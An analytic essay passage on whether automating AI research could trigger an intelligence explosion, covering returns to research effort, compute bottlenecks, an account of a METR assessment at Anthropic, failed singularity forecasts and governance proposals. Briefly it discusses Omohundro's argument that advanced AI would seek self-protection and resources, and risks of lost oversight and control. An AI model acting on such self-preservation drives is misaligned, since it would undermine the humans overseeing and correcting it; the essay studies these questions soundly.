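Research effort is almost as uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and if total effort only doubled, an r of 1 would become 1.6. Effort might also have grown much faster recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. We therefore don't know whether r is above or below 1, and the model gives opposite predictions in the two cases.

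### When researchers have to wait for experiments

All of these estimates come from a period when laboratories were adding computers as well as people. In a pure software explosion, the number of machine researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips, and the researchers might have to wait for each other's experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the final training of its products using the other 10 per cent.

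How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low σ means that researchers can't do much without more experiments. A high σ means that they can make up for the shortage by designing better ones, or by predicting the results. A standard formula for total research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

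L is now the number of researchers alone, and E is the computing power for experiments. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L × E. The table shows how R changes when L grows and E stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

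With a σ of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would less than triple the amount of research. With a σ of 0.8, the ceiling is a sixteenfold increase in research, which would be dramatic enough for most purposes. Even with a σ of 1, where there is no ceiling, the shortage of chips could prevent an explosion, because each doubling of researchers then counts for only half a doubling of effort. This halves r, so an r of 1.9 becomes 0.95 and progress slows down.

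In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed. In their main model, σ was about 2.6, which implies that researchers could easily replace computing power. In their other model, which assumes that experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest systems, σ was about zero. They had data from only a handful of companies, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

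The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. As software becomes more efficient, a given kind of experiment needs less computing power, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run more of them. That helps if small experiments are informative, but not if a new method can be judged only in a system as large as the one it is meant to improve, because the largest systems keep using all the computing power available.

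Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that software progress has been faster for large AI systems than for small ones, which suggests that many discoveries help only when developers also have more chips. In the extreme case they describe, software can improve a system's capability only up to a limit set by the computers used to train it, so further discoveries would be useless if the number of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large systems because they expected to have large systems. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

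Money and politics could make chips scarce. The computing power used to train notable AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth can't continue for many more years without using a large share of the world's income. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, investigated whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. The team also saw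 test scores for unreleased systems, records of training and staffing, and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes findings that Anthropic's systems had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). He also reports METR's broader judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its systems about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

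The range from other reasonable analyses, which Bot Mutiny reports as 1.1 to 2.9, is a better guide than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR included systems from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its systems might be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The starting point also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. However, the public figures may lag behind progress inside the company. An earlier estimate for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased systems.

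METR was confident that faster growth in training computers had not caused the acceleration. If so, the software may have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a system's index score depends on its training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose that computing power had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. If computing power kept growing at that rate, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year for the score to rise 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly three times the earlier exponential rate. The calculation is only a rough guide because the growth figures are for the industry, not Anthropic. But it suggests that either research on software has changed a great deal or the index exaggerates the improvement. METR allowed for the second possibility. Chan and Huamani report its warning that progress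 on "messy" tasks might not have sped up as much, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR called this judgement very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

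The several kinds of evidence for AI's share all have problems. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal system made them around 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers found much smaller gains. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

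Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The gain would be smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding contributes a third of the value of research and the rest stays the same, output rises by the cube root of 8, which is 2. The assumption about the value of a line is doubtful, because AI makes it easy to write long programs, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

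AI progress can speed up a great deal without AI doing the research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities and found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented this method, and it brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. In spring 2026, Todd thought the recent surge was more likely to come from causes such as a larger model than from a feedback loop. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

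METR's study is stronger evidence than any of these, because its staff saw data on causes that outsiders can only guess at. But readers can't check the most important part. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He may be right, but readers then have to rely on METR's reputation for the 80 per cent figure, and even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

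METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Even if there is no obvious bottleneck at the current pace of progress, one may appear at a much faster pace.

### One-off speed-ups and self-sustaining loops

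Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's results leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. Recursive self-improvement requires the speed-up to produce further speed-ups, and a doubled pace isn't enough to show that it will.

In one hypothetical case, r is 1, and research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. A new AI tool then permanently doubles the productivity of all research. Software improves twice as fast at first, but it soon becomes better than it would otherwise have been, and so harder to improve, while the tool stays the same. The comparison case is a loop in which AI does all the research, r is 1.2, λ is 1, and progress also starts at twice the old pace.

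| Time since the change | Pace after a one-off doubling of effort | Pace in a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 times the old pace | 2.0 times the old pace |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 7.5 |

The one-off doubling eventually makes the software twice as efficient as it would have been, a gain equal to about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. For a tool that made research ten times as productive, the gain would be about two years. Either would be a great achievement for a laboratory, but progress would then return to its old pace.

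Anthropic kept up its faster pace for about a year. That is hard to explain by one fixed gain in productivity and easier to explain by a series of better tools, each arriving before the effect of the last had faded. Even so, the loop may not sustain itself, because the company was also hiring people and buying chips to build those tools. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff or chips. Nobody can test this at a company that is growing as fast as it can, so they tried to calculate the answer.

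### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Their calculation covers the period before AI does all the research. If r is 1, doubling software efficiency keeps progress steady only if it also doubles research effort. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a system's score on the Epoch index. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to reach the threshold.

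They then estimated the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos, spread over those 16 points, is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by only about half, and progress would slow without more people and chips.

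Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure because it is probably too high. If a generous estimate falls short of the threshold, the true value should fall further short. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 instead of 4, each point adds only about 3 per cent. But the threshold depends on r. If r is 1.8, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues cited, each point has to add only about 9 per cent, and the fourfold estimate meets that condition. So the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends as much on the disputed value of r as on how productive Anthropic's staff are.

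It is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they expect the gain per point to keep increasing. If Anthropic's staff really did become twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal system, and that system was less than 4.5 points better, the loop was past the threshold even with an r of 1. METR was right not to trust the polls that far, but they show how quickly the loop might pass the threshold.

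METR's results are consistent with these. Progress at Anthropic could have doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, even if the loop is still too weak to continue without more people and chips. The two sets of results are not independent checks on each other, because the paper's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, and METR supported the research.

Contrary to what many people expect, the loop could become self-sustaining while people still do part of the research, if each improvement helps them enough. It could also fail to become self-sustaining after full automation, as in the case where r is 0.7. McCandlish's statement summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a system. This limitation matters less than whether each new system makes a larger difference to research than the one before.

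### Growth spurts

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. AI is likely to be much better at some parts of research than at others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness could produce a "growth spurt" that ends by itself.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training will always need at least half the original computing power, however much AI improves that one. Rapid progress can continue only if AI starts to improve the other process too.

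Some improvements are also tightly limited. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. AI already does well at tasks like this because a computer can check the result in minutes. It takes much longer to find out whether a new design for the whole system works well.

Deciding what to work on used to be the clearest example of something AI couldn't do. Anthropic tested Claude on decisions its researchers had faced. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The company ran the test itself, and the test covered choosing between a few options rather than coming up with them. Still, the result is some evidence that a spurt of progress wouldn't necessarily end where human judgement used to be essential.

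### Nordhaus's tests

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies, and much of it is secret. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that anyone can apply with public statistics. He asked what would have to be happening in the economy if better computing were going to make growth accelerate without limit.

One group of tests is based on what people buy. Suppose that the output of information technology grows by 20 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent. If people spend 5 per cent of their money on information technology, the economy grows by 2.9 per cent. If they respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their income on it, that share might reach 50 per cent, and growth would be 11 per cent. If they don't spend the savings on more information technology and its share falls to 1 per cent, growth falls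 to 2.2 per cent, even though the technology's output still grows by 20 per cent a year. The test is therefore whether information technology's share of spending is rising.

The other group covers how companies produce things. If machines can replace workers easily enough, companies should use more and more capital per unit of output, capital owners should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. This is the same substitution question as the one about experiments, applied to the whole economy. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of the trends were not moving in the required direction and capital's share of income was rising too slowly.

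His data predate current AI systems, but more recent evidence doesn't yet look different. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Nordhaus's tests work well against the claim that economic growth is about to explode, but they are much less useful for detecting an explosion in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere, and the feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow ones. Software could improve explosively inside a few companies while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate, either because the new systems were good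 only at easily checked tasks or because other firms took years to adopt them. The tests would then detect the explosion late or not at all.

AI progress can also feed on itself through funding, before any effect appears in national statistics. A company with better AI can raise more money and buy more chips, which it uses to develop better AI. The leading laboratories' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. For now, that funding depends largely on what investors expect AI to do, so their forecasts affect how fast the technology develops.

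## How well singularity reasoning has forecast

Investors who bet on rapid AI progress can learn from older forecasts of explosive growth. The most precise came from a 1960 formula, which predicted that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

### The population singularity of 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and cooperate, and the three authors suggested that a larger human population would therefore grow faster:

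dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The best fit had k = 0.99, which makes the exponent about 2.01, so this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth. The solution is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

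The next table compares the formula with rounded population figures from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*. Each growth rate is the yearly average over the previous ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
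| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For thirty years the formula's forecasts looked accurate or, if anything, too low. In the 1970s and 1980s they were closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and in 1987 Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

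Sources disagree about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s and IBTimes UK to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The table explains most of the disagreement. In the 1970s, population began to grow more slowly than the formula predicted, but it was still above the predicted level and didn't fall below it until the 1990s.

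World population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after von Foerster's paper came out, and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

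The formula would have hit a biological limit. In 2025 it required growth of about 50 per cent a year. If women of childbearing age are a quarter of the population, each would have needed to have about two children that year. But the formula failed long before it reached that limit. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual reasons, including contraception, city life, and better education and jobs for women. Technology kept improving, but families stopped using the gains to have more children. This broke a link in the feedback loop that the formula treated as fixed.

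"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presented an infinite population as what would follow if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, not as the expected outcome. It recommended halving the birth rate, which has since happened. Growth didn't stay on the curve, so the forecast's condition was never met, but apart from the quality of the fit, there had been little reason to think it would be.

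They also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is true if the extrapolation is measured in calendar years, but the population in their formula grows 29-fold from the year 0 to 1960 and another 23-fold by 2024. Extrapolating even a short time ahead is risky near a singularity because the quantity changes so much in that time.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that von Foerster's group would have predicted infinite world economic output on 23 July 2005 if they had applied the same method to output figures from the year 1 to 1973.

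Yakovenko refitted the population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the steep hyperbola describes only the years from 1700 to 2000. A much slower curve fits the previous eleven thousand years. Instead of a singularity, he forecast a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. UN demographers expect about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and Popular Science put the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above his maximum. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, so he may not be wrong yet, but his forecast, like the singularity forecasts, relies on the shape of a curve.

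### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most AI forecasts aren't even based on a curve. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. He and Sotala then compared experts' predictions with those of journalists, writers and amateurs.

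Predicted dates for AI were commonly fifty years apart, and experts showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Both groups often put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

One popular explanation for predictions that AI is about twenty years away is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence for this pattern weak. A more innocent explanation is that someone who has no idea whether AI will take ten years or fifty might well say twenty-five.

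Their method also treats a forecast of "between 2030 and 2070" as 2050, which hides the forecaster's uncertainty. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks, because the sample of 15 is small and a prediction can only have failed by 2012 if its date was fairly early. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence, because if their dates differ by decades, most of them must be wrong by many years, whenever AI arrives.

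The study also tested the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The strict form of the law is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

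AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test. If the law held, older people would expect a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). Wishful thinking about death therefore doesn't seem to explain why predicted dates for AI are so poor. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, which could save someone's life more directly than human-level AI would. Maes reported such a pattern for uploading, but nobody kept her data.

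The difficulty of the task better explains the poor record of these forecasts. Research on expertise has found that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI are forecasting something that has never existed, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is a lot of routine work, from insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, and Armstrong and Sotala regard Moore's law as the greatest example of this predictability. Insight is harder to predict. Nobody can say, for example, when a mathematician will have the idea that settles a famous conjecture. Forecasters who derived a date for AI directly from Moore's law assumed that only grind remained, usually without arguing for it.

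### What philosophical arguments contributed

Philosophers rarely give dates, so a study of predicted dates can't show whether their arguments are useful. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail, and the contrast between the first two is the most instructive.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The proposers were among the best-qualified people in the world, had already built computers or written programs, and broke the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, and that it was wildly wrong.

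Nine years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context, and he noticed that early successes in AI tended to lead to grand claims and then disappointment. He was right about all of this, for roughly the reasons he gave. But he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit, and he didn't foresee that researchers would find ways around the obstacles he identified.

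In his Chinese room argument, from 1980, John Searle imagined following written instructions to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. He accepted that such a program might behave exactly like a person, but Armstrong and colleagues still drew predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One was that programs which manipulate labels such as "red" and "block" would fail outside their small artificial worlds, and they did. Another was that a project built from brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than one that used ordinary programming. This prediction is still hard to judge, because today's neural networks borrow something of the brain's structure but run on ordinary chips.

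The case closest to the singularity is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any advanced AI, even one built to play chess, would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that an AI could develop such drives, but the claim that it very probably would needs further assumptions, since many intelligent people don't want more power or intelligence.

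Armstrong and colleagues concluded from Dreyfus's success that philosophers can contribute useful ideas to AI. They also concluded, more generally, that all the predictors had been overconfident, and that predictions based on models were better than those based only on expert intuition. Dreyfus and Searle identified real obstacles, and Omohundro showed that an outcome was possible, but none of them gave a date, and Omohundro didn't establish how likely the outcome was. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has a similar weakness, since it supports the possibility of an explosion much better than its probability or speed.

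Five famous cases can't show how often philosophers are right, and the assessors already knew how most of the cases had turned out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged the worst problem, which is that a sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth scientists over Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues found no reliable way for that reader to have known better.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's score

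Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't arrive in the twentieth century. Nobody can score Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 yet, because four years remain. He also forecast that the means to create it would exist by 2023, which is almost impossible to check, since nobody knows what the means are until somebody succeeds.

A 25-year range is a better kind of forecast than a single date, and Vinge deserves some credit even if he misses. If superhuman AI arrived in 2033, he would have been off by three years on a forecast made forty years ahead, which most planners would be happy with. But that would be only one forecast, and when dozens of people guess, someone is likely to come close by luck.

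Kurzweil has a longer record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each judged a random selection, and one of them worked through the whole list. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42 per cent were at least weakly true (27 per cent "true" and 15 per cent "weakly true"), 14 per cent were "weakly false" and 32 per cent were "false". They couldn't classify the rest.

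Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94 per cent), and later 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). These rates are about twice what the volunteers found. The lists of predictions weren't identical, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. This is hard to judge without knowing how well another well-informed engineer would have done in 1999. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They advised readers to trust his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement.

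Even the model supports only part of what Kurzweil claims. His predictions for 2009 mostly tested whether computers would keep getting cheaper and what people would do with them. His date of 2045 for the singularity also depends on how computing power turns into intelligence, which those predictions barely tested. He also predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that it can pass for a person in conversation. That claim can be checked well before 2045.

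### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson instead based his forecast on a reference class, a set of past cases that are supposed to resemble the new one. His cases are the hunting, farming and industrial economies. Growth became about 246 times as fast when farming replaced hunting, and about 144 times as fast when industry replaced farming. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, so if a new mode of growth speeds up growth by a similar factor, world output will double every 9 to 16 days.

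The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require any theory of intelligence. Its weakness is that three modes give only two transitions, and the two ratios could easily be similar by chance. Even on the generous assumption that the ratios are random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a third draw gives a 95 per cent range for the new doubling time of about 49 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, growth would be slower than in the industrial mode.

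Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether a pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law probably would have, given a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's sequence seems more fragile, since Europe might have had little coal, or the ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution. Hanson could reply that he needs only the size of the jumps to be regular, not their dates. But if the pace of each revolution also depended on accidents, there is little reason to expect the next jump to be the same size.

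He offered the pattern only as a weak suggestion, which seems about right. The pattern is good evidence against the claim that growth could never speed up a hundredfold, because that has apparently happened twice.

### Recent scores

In the last few years forecasters have made AI predictions that can be checked within months. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes almost month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by about the end of 2027. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

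At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three. The authors graded their own scenario, much as Kurzweil asked reviewers to grade his predictions, but they reported a result that counted against their dates. The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario, in which people still do most of the research that improves AI systems. The scenario departs furthest from an ordinary trend later, when AI speeds up its own development.

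Expert panels have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, if it arrives this century. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks might therefore still be right about AGI, if high scores turn out to be a poor guide to real work.

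According to Todd, the average estimate for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, went from 50 years away to five in the four years after 2020. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, about six years away, so the expected wait has stopped shrinking. The median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was August 2028.

These shifts suggest that the old dates contained little information, because a forecaster who has already accounted for the evidence shouldn't expect to move a date by decades in a few years. They don't show that the new dates are right. If the Metaculus date of 2032 is correct, it will fall just outside Vinge's window.

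Good and the Dartmouth group predicted advances much too early, *AI 2027* has been somewhat too early so far, and the expert panel has been too late on benchmarks. So there is no simple correction, such as adding twenty years to enthusiasts' predictions.

### Dates, mechanisms and direction

A forecaster can be wrong about when something will happen but right about how, or right only about the direction of change.

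| Forecast | Date | Mechanism | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's group, 1960: infinite population in 2026 | Wrong | Broke down from the 1960s | Right about growth, wrong about acceleration |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong | Partly seen, with people still involved | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers near their limit | None given | Right about the obstacles | Wrong |
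| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence from 2005 to 2030 | Still open | Right about hardware, otherwise untested | Right so far |
| Kurzweil, 1999: statements about 2009 | 42% of judgements favourable | Right about computing | Right |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superintelligence by about the end of 2027 | Behind schedule in 2025 | Partly seen | Right so far |

Singularity writers have been most accurate about the direction of progress. They expected machines to become far more capable when many clever people, including a good critic like Dreyfus, did not. But direction is the easiest part to forecast, and a correct forecast of it doesn't support an explosion over steady progress. Walsh also expects superhuman machines, but without runaway growth.

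The record on mechanisms is harder to judge. Good's idea that machines would help to design better machines, which he had when computers filled rooms, now describes how leading laboratories work. It is still unknown whether the process can sustain itself, as his argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

A mechanism can be useful even when its predicted date is worthless, because people can use it to decide what to measure. Von Foerster's group had said that the population growth rate would increase as population rose. Anyone testing this claim would have watched the growth rate, which peaked in 1963 and was clearly falling by the 1970s. Someone who only compared total population with the formula would have had no reason to doubt the formula until the 1990s.

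## What the idea should change in planning

A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether one is coming. Some researchers want it to start preparing now. Others think the idea should change few plans, either because nobody could prevent an explosion or because one is unlikely.

### The case for preparing

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect this to confront people with one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about developments such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

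Technology might speed up much more than the institutions that govern it. Suppose that the progress of the past century had taken only ten years. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would have shrunk to less than four months, and the 23 years from Hiroshima to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to just over two years. If diplomats had still needed 23 years to agree on the treaty, technology would have advanced by 230 years in the meantime.

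Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment matters, meaning whether AI systems act as people intend. If alignment fails, humanity loses power for good, and if it succeeds, the aligned AI solves everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence. They discuss several kinds of exception, and simple examples show why each might need attention now:

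- **Problems that arise early.** Someone might use AI to design a virus before there is a superintelligence to design the vaccine.
- **Opportunities that close early.** Rival states might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, and refuse once one of them is ahead.
- **Precedents.** The first rules about who owns resources in space might be hard to change later.
- **Time lags.** Vaccine factories take years to build, however good the advice.

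This is a good argument for starting early on those problems, but it doesn't show that early work would succeed. Rules for digital beings, for example, might depend on details that nobody can know yet, which is Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics.

Alan Chan and colleagues make a more urgent case in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). His co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but automating the research could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can copy AI systems. New dangers could then arrive faster than society can adapt, and people could have little oversight of the research.

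They do not claim to know that this will happen. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain, and that a shortage of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs might prevent one. They want governments to act anyway because, once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Their recommendations fall into three groups:

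- **Visibility.** Place auditors inside the leading companies, and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve and how they divide their research spending.
- **Control.** Set safety requirements and a speed limit on capabilities, keep the research in secure and isolated facilities, build the option of shutting down dangerous experiments, and develop ways to verify international agreements.
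- **Preparation.** Write emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control, and give citizens and branches of government the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

### What a slower pace could buy

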